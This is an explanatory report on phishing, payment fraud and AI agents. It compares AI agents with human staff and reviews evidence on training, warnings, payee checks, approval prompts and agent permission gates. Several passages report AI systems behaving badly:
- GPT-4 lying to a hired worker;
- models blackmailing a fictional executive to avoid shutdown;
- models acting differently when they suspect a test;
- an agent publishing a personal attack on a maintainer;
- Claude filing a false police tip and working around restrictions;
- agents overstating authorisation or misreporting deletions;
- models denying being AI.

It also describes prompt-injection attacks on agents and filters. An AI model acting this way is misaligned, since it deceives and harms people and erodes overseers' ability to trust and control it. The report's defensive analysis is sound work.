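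These recipients had unusually good reason to be suspicious, because they were taking part in a study of misbehaving agents and knew that Ash was one. Bethany and colleagues' experiment is probably a better guide to how people would usually respond. Employees in that experiment clicked far more often when an email seemed to come from their supervisor. A compromised agent would have the supervisor's real account and could see what the supervisor and employee had last discussed.

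Writing back to ask whether the request is genuine would be a poor check, because the agent might well answer instead of the person it acts for. Like a deceived account manager, it could confirm the request in good faith, since its records would show that it had received the instruction.

### GPT-4 and the hired worker

An attacker was using the agent in all the cases so far, but AI systems have also deceived or pressured people when no attacker was involved.

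The best-known early case dates from 2023. Before OpenAI released GPT-4, the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, tested whether the model could carry out tasks that might help it escape human control. One required solving a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated visitors. GPT-4 asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, to solve it. The worker asked, half joking, whether he was talking to a robot. GPT-4, which had been told to write out its reasoning, wrote that it should not reveal it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and he gave it the answer.

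The TaskRabbit worker was real, but the situation was staged by a researcher, who directed GPT-4 to the site and carried out its actions there. Nobody told the model to lie, though, and its written reasoning is fairly direct evidence that it chose the excuse to mislead the worker. Since the lie served the task it had been given, the episode is not evidence that GPT-4 had aims of its own.

### Blackmail in a made-up company

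In 2025 Anthropic tested what 16 leading models from several developers would do with access to a company's email. In the best-known scenario, the agent learned from the emails that an executive was having an affair and intended to shut it down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%.

The company, the executive and the affair were all fictional, and the researchers had deliberately left the agent few other ways to avoid being shut down. The percentages therefore don't estimate how often a real agent would blackmail someone, and Anthropic said it had seen no such behaviour in real use. The experiment does show that a model can find something compromising in a mailbox, work out whom it would hurt, and use it. Many of the models wrote in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical and went ahead anyway,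 so misunderstanding the situation doesn't explain the blackmail.

Models sometimes remarked that they might be in a test. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of runs where it said the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of runs where it said it was being tested. This could mean that staged tests make models look safer than they are. It could also mean that a model that had already decided against blackmail was more likely to comment on how artificial the story seemed.

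The problem has grown since then. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 appeared to treat the situation as a test, and let that affect a substantive choice, in 43% of the transcripts from one of Anthropic's audits. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. cheema criticises Anthropic for giving almost no estimate of how this changes the model's behaviour. Good results for recent models in staged scenarios are therefore weaker evidence than they would be if the models could not recognise a test.

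### A maintainer under pressure

In a real case in February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun submitted code to Matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain Matplotlib, rejected the code because the project wanted people to do that kind of work. The agent then looked into Shambaugh's past contributions and published a blog post that accused him of prejudice and suggested that he felt threatened by AI.

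Shambaugh did not give in, and wrote publicly about the incident. The agent's owner later said anonymously that they had not told it to write the post, although its standing instructions encouraged it to hold its ground. If that is true, the agent responded to a rejected contribution with a personal attack that nobody had asked for, but the only evidence is the owner's anonymous statement.

The similar pressure on the maintainer of XZ Utils in 2022 probably took one attacker time and planning. An agent can now research and produce an attack on a named volunteer within hours, even if its owner didn't plan one.

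### A false tip to the police

In October 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during the company's evaluations and internal use. In July, for example, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip was marked as spam. The police said the two months Anthropic took to detect and report it were unacceptable.

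The model was working inside an AI company, but the police department was real and had not agreed to take part. Anthropic said that in most of the incidents Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. That suggests the model was trying to finish its task, and a false tip is not in itself evidence that it wanted to mislead the police. A model can invent details because a form requires them, without trying to affect the person who reads it.

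In a smaller example from *Agents of Chaos*, the agent Ash reported that it had deleted a secret email, but the email was still in the mailbox. Ash had wiped its own email program and apparently thought this had deleted the email. If an owner relies on an agent's account of its work, such an error can mislead them as easily as a lie.

Some false statements by agents are harder to put down to error. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* reports that Mythos 5.1 sometimes got around safety checks or faulty permission controls to finish a task, including by overstating what the user had authorised. Overstating this helped the model finish the task, but it doesn't show that the model had any goal beyond that. Whatever the reason for such statements, an agent's claim that its owner has approved a payment may be false even when no attacker is involved.

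### The agent compared with a human assistant

Executives have long relied on assistants to decide which callers and requests reach them. The experiments tested AI agents and people separately, so any comparison is rough. Agents seem better than people at checking facts but worse at knowing who they are dealing with.

An agent checks the thousandth email of the day as carefully as the first, and it doesn't get tired, unlike one victim in CERT's files who answered late at night. But thousands of owners may have agents with the same model and similar instructions, so an attacker who finds a message that works on one agent can expect it to work on many others. A story that fools one human assistant may fail with the next. A few words of instruction can also change an agent's behaviour far more than a person's. A human assistant asked to avoid delays would be very unlikely to start accepting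 97% of false messages.

An AI agent's speed helps its owner with routine work, but it also helps an attacker by leaving people less time to step in. The New York investment firm kept its $2.85 million because the payment took long enough for somebody to stop it. An agent with authority to pay could have sent the money within seconds.

An agent can also have difficulty ending a conversation that a human assistant would end. One of the researchers in *Agents of Chaos* was angry that Ash had published his name without permission, and he rejected each remedy it offered as inadequate. Ash agreed to delete names from its memory, then to show him what it had removed, and finally to leave the server. It announced more than a dozen times that it had finished responding, but replied whenever somebody else wrote to it.

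Agents and people are most evenly matched on memory. An agent with access to a mailbox can find every invoice a supplier has ever sent and notice at once that the bank details are new, while a person might not remember the old ones. However, someone who has worked for the same employer for years knows the employer's voice, habits and friends, and would still remember a suspicious caller who rang back on a different line. Ash in effect forgot the person posing as Chris when that person opened a new conversation. An attacker may also be able to change what an agent remembers, as the researcher who edited Ash's rules did.

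Agents could make better use of memory by warning each other about suspicious requests, as Doug did with Mira. The same researcher had asked each of them to move a file, and Doug refused while Mira agreed. When they later discussed the requests, without anyone asking them to, Doug warned Mira that the requests followed a pattern, and Mira said it would stop complying. Very few of the MITRE employees who received a foreign recruiter's email reported it, so agents that routinely share their suspicions could be an improvement. But they could share mistakes just as quickly, as when Doug and Mira reassured each other about Andy's account.

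Software can also require an agent to ask its owner for approval. OpenAI says the people who set up its workplace agents decide when an agent needs approval, for example before it sends an email. An agent has no reason to fear annoying its owner by asking, whereas that kind of fear kept many of Hofling's nurses from questioning a doctor.

The agents in *Agents of Chaos* asked for help at the wrong times. They often asked for detailed instructions for ordinary work, even when told to act on their own. Yet when a researcher who was not Ash's owner asked it to destroy an email containing her secret, Ash proposed wiping its entire email setup, which had taken its owner a long time to get working. It asked the researcher, rather than its owner, for confirmation before going ahead.

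## Defences that rely on people noticing

An agent that asks its owner to approve a payment helps only if the owner notices when something is wrong. Employers mostly try to make staff more likely to notice through training and tests. CREST's *Phishing Your Staff* reports that 88% of organisations measure how many staff click in phishing simulations, and that 42% have issued disciplinary warnings for security breaches.

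### What large trials of training found

In embedded training, the employer sends staff harmless imitation phishing emails, and anyone who clicks the link lands on a page of advice. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, tested this on 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, who received eight monthly test emails in 2023. The organisation randomly assigned staff to five groups. Four saw different kinds of training page when they clicked, and the control group saw only an error message.

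Across ten different emails, the trained groups clicked an average of 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. The choice of email mattered far more. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, but nearly 31% clicked on one about vacation policy. By the eighth month, 56% of employees had clicked at least once.

The average gain was small partly because the training reached few people. Employees saw a training page only after clicking, so many in the "trained" groups had not yet seen one. If the number who had clicked rose steadily, about 30% had seen a page by the time a typical later email arrived. If the whole gain came from those people, it averaged about six percentage points among them. Even they got little instruction, since more than half of the visits to a training page ended within ten seconds.

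The trial also offers some evidence on how long the effects of training last, a question that Bullée's small groups left open. All staff had to take a separate security course every year, and those who had finished it in the past month clicked about as often as those who were overdue. Either the course had no benefit or its benefit faded within weeks.

*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Capkun, 2022) reports a worse result from an earlier trial, which followed 14,733 employees of a large company for 15 months and sent each eight test emails. Half were assigned to see a training page if they fell for an email. That half clicked on about 6.1% of the emails, compared with 5.2% in the other half. The page may have given people a false sense of security. Among survey respondents who remembered it, 43% said it had made them feel safe and 40% said the company was protecting them from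 bad emails. Only 151 people completed the survey. Reading the page was voluntary, so the trial did not test compulsory training.

Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, tested compulsory lessons at an American financial technology company with 12,511 participants. Afterwards, 10.5% of trained staff clicked on a test email, compared with 9.8% of untrained staff. The title overstates this result, because the company left only 462 people untrained and the 95% confidence interval runs from a reduction in clicks of about 2 percentage points to an increase of about 3.5. The result is compatible with a benefit as large as the one in the hospital trial.

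Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, analysed 17 test email campaigns sent to 19,341 university staff between 2016 and 2020. Employees who clicked on one test email clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for everyone else. Much of that gap exists because some people are always more likely to click. After adjusting for this, they estimate that clicking and then seeing a training page raised the chance of clicking next time by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. Everyone who clicked saw a page, so the effect of the page can't be separated from the effect of the click. The increase almost vanished when the page used emotional or rule-of-thumb appeals and urged people to report suspicious emails. That is a useful lead, but the 17 pages also followed different emails, which could explain the difference.

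### The case for training

Training does better in the laboratory. In the studies that Ho and colleagues review, volunteers usually got better at spotting phishing, and the improvement lasted from several days to a few months. In one study, volunteers spent 15 minutes on the material, which hospital staff almost never did. Perhaps training works and the problem is getting people to do it.

The hospital data give this some support. Among staff assigned interactive lessons, those who had completed one had 19% lower odds of clicking later than those who had not. If this were only because more careful people tend to finish lessons, completing static pages should also have been associated with fewer clicks. Instead, each additional static page completed was associated with 18.5% higher odds of clicking. This doesn't show that the pages did harm, because people could complete several pages only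 by failing several tests.

Some workplace studies also support training. In several, staff clicked on fewer test emails over time, but these studies had no untrained group for comparison, so the later emails may just have been easier to spot. Because click rates range from 2% to 31% depending on the email, an employer can produce almost any trend by choosing which emails to send.

A better argument for training comes from the hardest emails in the study by Rozema and Davis, which had few visible flaws and fitted the recipient's work. Training's effect on clicks was nine to ten percentage points more favourable for these than for easy emails. Part of that difference arose because trained staff seemed to click on easy emails more than untrained staff did. The difference also depends on only about 170 untrained people who would have received a hard email, so the finding needs repeating before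 anyone relies on it.

Defenders also argue that the main benefit of training, which click rates miss, is that staff report attacks sooner and more often. According to *Does Phishing Training Work?*, an early poster on the same research, interactive training raised reporting by 37% among about 4,000 employees. In the full study, 9.9% of people with interactive training reported the email, compared with 8.9% of the untrained, a difference that could easily be chance. There was no good evidence of faster reporting either. In the untrained group, two-thirds of the emails were reported before anyone clicked, compared with three-quarters in the group that had only lectures and under a third in the interactive group. These fractions come from 17 emails, too few to rank the groups.

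Most of training's benefit may come from reminding people that phishing exists, and a reminder takes less time than a lesson. In a smaller follow-up by Lain's team, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), training reduced clicks slightly. But according to Ho and colleagues' summary, employees who got only an email warning of the consequences of failing another test did just as well.

None of these trials compared staff trained to resist personalised messages or cloned voices with an untrained group, and no published trial from 2026 seems to have done so. *AI Goes Phishing*, from BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute behind the Braunschweig experiment, recommends including personalised attacks in training. It also notes that all the participants had already had security training, and 10% still clicked on the AI-tailored emails. Francia and colleagues want staff to learn that personal details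 don't prove a message is genuine, but they did not test such a lesson. KnowBe4's *The Workforce Has a Blind Spot, and It's Ringing* promotes more than 100 voice phishing lessons that the company sells, and says its method has "a proven track record". KnowBe4 also supplied the annual course at UC San Diego Health, where having taken it recently made no measurable difference.

### Warnings and pooled reports

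Warnings did much better than training in the trial by Lain and colleagues. A third of the employees saw a short note above each test email saying that it looked suspicious, a third saw a note that listed reasons, and a third saw no note. The group without warnings clicked 3,964 times, compared with 1,427 for the short note and 1,289 for the detailed one. The short note cut clicks by about two-thirds, and the detailed note was not reliably better.

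In daily use, warnings would probably help less. The company put them only on its own test emails, and some employees may have learned that a warning meant a test. A real mail system would also put them on some legitimate messages, so people might start to ignore the warnings. A system can also warn only about messages it detects as suspicious.

The company also added a button for reporting suspicious emails. Staff used it throughout the 15 months without tiring of it, and reported about 9.4% of the test emails. About a tenth of those reports arrived within five minutes of the email and 30% to 40% within half an hour. Of the reports about real emails, 68% were accurate, or 79% if reporting spam counts as correct. Software sorted most of them, leaving the IT department about 1.5 emails a day to check by hand. In the last five months, the reports exposed 252 real phishing campaigns totalling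 28,830 emails.

Pooled reports work because the organisation needs only one person to notice, just as an attacker needs to fool only one. If each recipient independently has a 9.4% chance of reporting, the chance of at least one report rises quickly:

| Recipients | Chance that someone reports |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9% |
| 10 | 63% |
| 100 | over 99.9% |

This works well against attacks sent to many people at once, such as most of the lateral phishing of 2018 or the recruiter's email at MITRE. It does little against a thief who reads a supplier's mail and writes to one clerk, because the clerk's colleagues don't receive the message and so can't raise the alarm. Lain and colleagues sent no individually tailored emails. Their closest test to business email compromise was to be a message that seemed to come from the chief executive, but it caused so much confusion that the company cancelled it.

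Employers can also weaken reporting by punishing mistakes. In Lain's trial, 6% of the people who fell for an email and saw no training page reported it immediately afterwards. Such reports are especially valuable because they reveal an attack that has already worked, but employees have to admit a mistake to make them. The employers in CREST's figures who issue disciplinary warnings give staff a reason to stay silent.

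### Recognising fake voices and faces

Listeners in Barrington and colleagues' experiment identified 61% of cloned voices. In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, which used recordings of scam calls, listeners told AI from human speakers only 37.5% of the time, worse than guessing. They seem to have relied on misleading cues. They took hesitations and breathing sounds as signs of a human speaker, and several thought smooth or monotonous human recordings were artificial. An attacker can easily add hesitations, so teaching staff to listen for a robotic voice could make them more confident without making them more accurate.

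People do little better with video. In 2024, Alexander Diel and colleagues pooled 56 papers on deepfakes and found that people's average accuracy was about 57% for video and 52% for text, neither reliably better than chance. Detection software is also less accurate outside the laboratory. *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, by Nuria Alina Chandra and colleagues (2025), tested openly available detectors on fakes that had circulated online in 2024. On a standard accuracy measure, the detectors scored about half as high as they had on older test sets, for both video and audio. Commercial detectors did better, but not as well as human forensic analysts. Fakes have improved since then, and detectors may have too.

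Asking the other party whether they are an AI doesn't help either. Gressel and colleagues instructed three commercial models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to pose as a person, then asked each one five such questions 20 times. The models never identified themselves as AI.

Recognising that a message was written by AI may not help a clerk tell whether the request in it is genuine. Honest suppliers also use AI to write emails, so even a perfect detector of AI writing would flag many genuine invoices and miss any false invoice that a thief had written without AI.

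### What filters and AI models can flag

AI models can judge a message directly, often well. Heiding and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 97.25% of 363 phishing emails and none of 18 honest ones. With so few honest emails, the actual false-alarm rate could have been as high as 15%. Models caught more phishing when asked whether an email was suspicious than when asked its purpose. Oddly, Claude caught every phishing email that human experts had carefully written but only 81% of the everyday ones.

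*Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025) gives a better idea of false alarms:

| Model | Phishing caught, English | Honest email flagged, English | Honest email flagged, Bangla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 88.9% | 2.4% | 30.6% |
| GPT-4o | 88.9% | 10.0% | 12.9% |
| Grok-3 | 100% | 24.1% | 44.1% |

The published percentages are consistent with a test of about nine phishing emails and 170 honest ones, so the share caught is very uncertain and the false-alarm rates are more reliable. If 10 emails in 1,000 are phishing, a filter that matched Claude Sonnet 4's English results would catch about nine of them and flag 24 honest ones. At Bond and DePaulo's rates, human judges would suspect 386 honest ones. A clerk could check the filter's 33 flagged emails, but false-alarm rates are so much higher in Bangla that the same filter would be nearly useless there. Attackers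 could also get past the models between 10% and 40% of the time by rewording emails, switching language or using prompt injection, which works on a language-model filter as it does on any other agent.

Results for websites are similar. In *How Can We Effectively Use LLMs for Phishing Detection?* (2025), the GPT model caught 94% of phishing sites and wrongly flagged 3% of legitimate ones, while the Gemini model caught 90% and wrongly flagged 6%. GPT's false-alarm rate was low partly because it gave no verdict on another 22% of the legitimate sites. All these models are now well behind the best available, so a current one would probably do better on the same tests.

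Commercial filters detected none of the romance scams that Gressel and colleagues tested them on. The researchers had GPT-4.1 write 250 week-long conversations in which a scammer wins someone's trust, and human experts checked a sample for realism. The filters were Meta's Llama Guard 3, Google's Perspective and OpenAI's moderation tool. OpenAI's tool flagged 18.8% of the conversations, but always for the wrong reason. For example, it classed a fond remark about someone's awkwardness as harassment.

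The filters judged each message separately, and in the trust-building stage of a romance scam each message is harmless by itself. A scammer asks how someone's day went, remembers the answer and mentions a successful investment in passing. The request for money comes later, often from a different person on another platform. Llama Guard caught 97.6% of a comparison set of tax scams, whose messages contained threats and urgent demands. The other two filters caught none of those either, because their makers designed them to find abusive language, not fraud.

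A filter that analysed the whole conversation might detect intimacy growing quickly and then turning towards money. Gressel and colleagues recommend this approach but did not test it. Lee, Sul and colleagues (2026) try something similar for phone scams in *Vishing-Tactics-Bench*. They labelled the scammer's tactics in 5,645 calls and had software predict, after each turn, whether the call would end in harm. They found that the sequence of tactics can give early warning, but the calls were synthetic and all in Chinese. Real friends may also discuss investments, so avoiding false alarms on real conversations would be a serious test for any such system.

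### When the sender is real

In an account takeover, the supplier's address is genuine, and in a good-faith relay, the account manager is genuine too. If the clerk rang a deceived account manager, a voice detector would correctly classify the voice as human, which would reassure the clerk about a false request.

These attacks remove most of the evidence these defences rely on. The detailed warnings in Lain's trial listed problems such as a sender's name that did not match the address. In Heiding's tests, Claude often gave the sender's address as its reason for suspecting an email. The training page at the company Lain studied taught people to look for clues in the email itself. In Rozema and Davis's study, staff clicked on 7% of the easy emails and 15% of the hard ones. A message from a real supplier about a payment that is due would be even harder to recognise as an attack.

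The remaining clue is the request itself, and people do sometimes react to it. Workers in Francia and colleagues' study often distrusted requests for documents or account checks even when the email looked professional, although they knew that every message was simulated. But the buyer in the Kansas property sale paid even though the bank's location was odd, and a thief can remove that clue by using a money mule with an account at a local bank.

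Software could flag every request to change a supplier's bank details, but this would flag honest requests as well as false ones, and the two can be identical except for the account number. More training or a better model won't help the clerk tell them apart by reading, because the message doesn't show where the supplier really banks.

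## Defences built into procedures and systems

Procedures can direct the clerk to a more reliable source than the message itself, and systems can limit what one deceived person or agent can do.

### Calling a number already on file

A clerk can check a supplier's message independently by ringing the number in older records instead of using the contact details in the message. In *The Rising Tide of AI-Enabled Social Engineering Scams*, a guide from the law firm Skadden, Junck, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues recommend this kind of check for every emailed financial request. They don't say how much it helps, and apparently nobody has run a trial comparing companies that call back with companies that don't.

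The reasoning is still strong, because a thief who has forged an email address or taken over a mailbox doesn't usually control the supplier's telephone. The check fails if the thief has already changed the number in the clerk's records, or if the clerk uses a channel that the thief can open with the same stolen password. Junck and colleagues suggest a secure messaging platform as an alternative to a call, but at many companies one login covers both email and chat.

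The hardest case is when a trusted person passes on a false request in good faith. If a clerk calls to check, an account manager who believes the details will sincerely confirm them whether they are real or false, so the answer gives the clerk no evidence. A clerk who thought the odds were 9 to 1 that the request was genuine should still think so after the call.

The clerk learns more by asking how the account manager knows. If the answer is "finance emailed me", the clerk should ring the supplier's finance department, again on a number already on file, and ask someone who can check the supplier's own bank records to confirm the change. Suppose that person would always confirm a real change but would confirm a false one only one time in 50 (an illustrative figure). Confirmation then raises the odds that the change is real from 9:1 to 450:1.

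A request should be confirmed with someone who knows about it at first hand, such as the chief executive for a secret acquisition or the account's owner for a password reset. For new bank details, the clerk can also send a small payment and ask the payee's finance department exactly how much arrived, which makes somebody look at the real account. The clerk shouldn't ask through the account manager, who might pass the question to the thief. If the payment went to the thief's account, the thief can see the amount and answer correctly.

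In April 2025 a bank detected a fraud through a check that didn't rely on the supplier. The Oregon city government had sent its $6 million to an account that was already frozen because of the theft from the Missouri home buyer. According to the FBI, the receiving bank therefore asked the city's bank whether the wire instructions were valid, and they turned out to be fraudulent. The warning came from the account's history, which a thief can't change by deceiving the supplier's staff.

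### Two approvers

Many companies require two people to approve a large payment. How much this helps depends on whether the second person really makes a separate judgement:

chance that both miss a fraud = chance that the first misses it × chance that the second misses it when the first has

Suppose each approver, working alone, misses 20% of false requests. If two approvers judge independently, both will miss 4% (0.2 × 0.2). If the second always agrees with the first, the rate stays at 20% and the second approval adds no protection. The rate is also close to 20% if both approvers speak to the same fake lawyer, as could have happened in the Manhattan case.

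Hospitals have some of the best evidence on how people behave when a rule requires a second check. In the study *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020), observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses of medicine at a children's hospital. The rules required a second nurse to check 3,563 of those doses, but the second nurse checked only 36 of them (1.0%) independently. For another 92.5%, the first nurse shared information that could influence the second.

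The odds of an error were 11% lower with these required checks, but the difference was not statistically significant (the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 21% higher). When nurses double-checked voluntarily, the odds were 29% lower, though they may have done so when they had more time or were already being careful. The systematic review *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* found too little evidence to say that double-checking reduces errors, partly because most comparative studies did not establish whether the checks were independent.

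Two payment approvers who each miss 20% of frauds would together miss 19.8% if they judged payments independently as rarely as those nurses did and otherwise just agreed with each other. Approvers may well be more careful than the nurses, but they face a thief who can prepare a story for both of them, whereas a dosing error is an accident.

A company can make the second approver's judgement more independent by giving them the request and the supplier's record, but not the first approver's opinion, and having them make their own call. The operations department that stopped a $2.85 million payment at the New York investment firm had presumably never spoken to the impostors. In a good-faith relay, however, both approvers see a sincere message from the real account manager, so they tend to miss the same fraud unless one of them reaches the supplier's finance department.

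### Checking the name on the account

A bank can confirm to the clerk whose name is on the account, which an email cannot do. Britain has had such a check, Confirmation of Payee, since 2020, and an EU rule has required a similar one, Verification of Payee, since 9 October 2025. Under the EU rule, the payer's bank asks the payee's bank whether the name and account belong together (Banco de España, *New Verification of Payee service launches for free on 9 October 2025*, 2025). The answer is a match, a close match, no match or "verification not possible". For a close match, the payer sees the real name on the account.

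This check suits the most common form of the fraud, in which the clerk enters the supplier's real name with the thief's account number. It also works when the account manager passes on the thief's details in good faith, because the answer comes from the bank that holds the account.

The evidence that name checks reduce fraud is thin. Vixio, a regulatory news service, reported that Britain's payments regulator found the checks had reduced misdirected payments and prevented a larger rise in scams, but would not be enough alone. RegTech Analyst's *Verification of Payee* repeats a claim from Tietoevry Banking, a technology firm, that name checks in the Netherlands cut fraud by 81% and misdirected payments by 67%. The article gives no method for either figure.

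A survey in *Results from the first months of the Instant Verification Service*, from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, found that 68% of people in Latvia had noticed the new check. Half of those said such services had helped prevent incorrect transfers. That is about a third of the population, so most of these incorrect transfers were probably honest mistakes. Latvijas Banka runs one of the checking services, which handled 57.4 million requests in its first five months.

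False alarms are the main weakness of checking payees' names. In early figures from ABBL, Luxembourg's bankers' association, 60% of transfers produced a match, 19% a close match and 14% no match, while the other 7% could not be verified. At that rate, 1,000 payments would produce 140 "no match" warnings. Even if ten of the payments were fraudulent and the check caught them all, the other 130 warnings would be about legitimate payments. ABBL says the results depend largely on how accurately customers have recorded payees' names, so a company could reduce false alarms by correcting its supplier list.

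According to Natixis CIB's *Verification of Payee*, about 80% of 180 million payee checks in France gave a full or partial match in the first month, and the volume of transfers hardly changed. The steady volume suggests that the checks caused little inconvenience, but it could also mean that many people paid despite a warning. The check doesn't stop them because the payer still decides whether to go ahead, as PKO Bank Polski's *Safer euro payments* (2026) notes.

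A thief can also prepare the clerk for a mismatch, for instance by saying that another company now collects the supplier's debts. Or the thief can open an account for a real company with the supplier's name, as Rimasauskas did, and the check would then probably report a match.

### Delaying payments and recalling them

Most of the money lost to business email compromise leaves by wire transfer, according to CyberScoop, and a bank can sometimes freeze the money before the thief moves it on. In suitable cases, the FBI's Recovery Asset Team sends the details to a contact at the receiving bank and asks for a freeze, according to the FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process*. If the money has already moved to a second account, the team can try to follow it there.

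In 2025 the team did this 3,900 times. Thieves had tried to take $1.16 billion in those cases, and banks froze $679 million, or 58%. In one case, a bank acted only after the FBI got involved. Home buyers had wired $449,000 to a thief posing as their attorneys. They told their own bank, and the real attorneys tried several times to reach the receiving bank but got no response. When the FBI asked, the receiving bank reported that the full amount was still in the account.

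A typical victim should expect to recover less than 58%. Not all of the 3,900 attempts concerned business email compromise, and even if they had, they would have covered only about 16% of the year's complaints of that crime. The team presumably also acts mainly where it still has a chance of finding the money. Banks may freeze money without returning all of it to the victim.

Recalling a payment depends mainly on somebody noticing the fraud quickly, which is difficult in supplier fraud. If the real supplier allows 30 days for payment, it may not ask about the missing money for a month. A built-in delay before payment gives the clerk, a colleague or the bank more time to check, but it helps only if somebody does. Since October 2024, British banks have been allowed to hold a payment for up to 72 hours longer than usual if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. There is little evidence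 yet on how much this has helped.

### Logins, help desks and code words

A password works for anyone who has it, and so does a six-digit code if the thief enters it fast enough. Passkeys and physical security keys remove this weakness. The user's device holds a secret that it never sends, and uses it only for the website where it was registered. An employee who believes a fake login page is real still can't give the secret away, because the page's address doesn't match the registered one.

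The evidence for security keys is better than for most procedures, although it comes from Google, which makes them. Google said in 2018 that none of its more than 85,000 employees had lost a work account to phishing since it began requiring the keys in early 2017. In 2019 it reported that codes sent by text message stopped 96% of bulk phishing attacks but only 76% of targeted ones, while no user who relied only on a security key had fallen for targeted phishing.

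These logins make account takeover harder, but they don't stop attackers from using lookalike addresses. They also don't help if malware takes over a session after the employee has logged in, or if the company keeps passwords as a fallback. Junck and colleagues describe callers who pose as IT staff and ask employees for their login codes. An employee with a passkey has no code to read out, so a thief may instead call the help desk and pose as an employee who has lost their device. Clorox alleges that it was attacked in a similar way.

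A strict help desk treats a login reset as seriously as a payment. The agent ends the call and rings the employee's number on file, or asks the employee's manager to confirm who is calling. A date of birth or staff number proves little, since an attacker may already have it, and a video call no longer proves much either. The support for these rules is expert advice and cases where help desks failed to follow them. The rules leave some real employees locked out for hours, and agents may feel pressure to make an exception for an important caller.

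Code words are also supported only by expert advice. A family or team agrees on a word in advance, and anyone who receives an urgent request asks the caller for it. A cloned voice doesn't help a thief who doesn't know the word. But someone may have put the word in an email that the thief has read, and in a real emergency a frightened relative may forget it. Code words are useless against a good-faith relay, because the deceived account manager knows the word and will give it when asked.

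### Limiting what an agent may do

Software can enforce rules on a delegated agent, so its owner doesn't have to rely on the agent's judgement alone. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a gate that checks each action before the agent carries it out. In one test, a user asked an agent to pay a bill that contained a planted instruction to send money to somebody else. The agent tried to send the money, but the gate blocked the payment because the user had neither named the recipient nor paid them before.

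This is close to the rule the clerk's employer needs. It doesn't require anyone to recognise the fraud, and it applies equally to a planted instruction and a polite request from a supplier's hijacked mailbox. But it blocks the first payment to every honest new supplier until the owner names them. A rule about recipients also leaves other risks. In another *NOMOS* test, the agent prepared a transfer of $0 with the user's private payment data in the subject line.

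*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared ten defences against attackers who changed their approach after each failure. Against an agent running on GPT-4o-mini, these attacks succeeded 52.4% of the time with no defence and 7.7% of the time with Progent, which restricts an agent to the actions its task needs. Progent lowered the completion rate for ordinary tasks by at most seven percentage points across the main models tested. Filters that look for suspicious text did worse. One stopped every attack from a fixed list but let through 28% of those that adapted.

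Owners can also help by giving precise instructions, such as "pay this supplier £400 at the account we used last month" rather than "deal with my invoices". A standard set of attacks succeeded against the undefended GPT-4o-mini agent 87.5% of the time when owners left the choice of action to a document, for example by telling the agent to do everything on a web page's to-do list. The rates for the two more precise kinds of request were 64% and 43%.

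Verifiable agent identity is mostly still a proposal. *A2AS* (2025) suggests protecting an assistant that handles invoices with a certificate that limits it to reading, a tamper-evident record of each request, and human confirmation of bank details. A digital signature could also expose an impostor's agent by proving which agent sent a message. But if a thief has deceived a supplier's real agent into sending false bank details, its signature on them will still be valid.

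### Asking the owner to approve

One possible safeguard is to have an AI agent ask its owner before each payment. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 Americans who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions in a day of email and travel. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

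| Who decided | Actions beyond the task that were blocked | Questions per person | Time per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner, for every action | 59.6% | 18 | 142 seconds |
| A model, which asked the owner about some actions | 53.9% | 10 | 120 seconds |
| The owner's own standing rules | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

Owners who had to decide on every action still approved 40% of those nobody had requested. Some of these approvals were reasonable, since most people were happy for the agent to ring the airport and confirm a flight. Excluding that action, the approval rate was 32%. Owners spent about eight seconds on each decision, which is long enough to read a prompt but not to check a supplier's bank details.

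People were no safer when they wrote their own rules. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each type of action, and they chose "ask" 81% of the time, which postponed the decision. They then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Yan added some participants to this group without random assignment, so the comparison is a little weaker than in a fully randomised experiment. The agent also overreached on its own, with no thief trying to make the request look normal, and nobody's real money was at risk.

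Frequent prompts can make approval a weaker safeguard. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that both Anthropic and Perplexity regard approval fatigue, in which users get used to prompts and stop reading them, as a core weakness. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) gives the example of a guard that sends a reviewer 500 actions a day and is less safe as a result than one that sends five. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that 80 of 290 reports of agents mishandling files involved users who had let the agent act without asking. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), one software practitioner described almost abandoning review under pressure to deliver.

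*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a general plan can't catch a wrong detail inside it. If the account number on an invoice is new, a prompt that only asks "Pay the March invoice?" hides that from the owner. A better prompt would say that the number is new, show the old one and tell the owner where the new one came from.

OpenAI published three levels of safeguards for Operator, an earlier agent. The agent asked for confirmation before actions with real consequences, required the owner to watch while it used sensitive sites such as email, and refused some high-risk tasks. This saves the owner's attention for decisions that need it, but the owner still has to check independently whether a new account is genuine.

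### Separating what an agent reads from what it does

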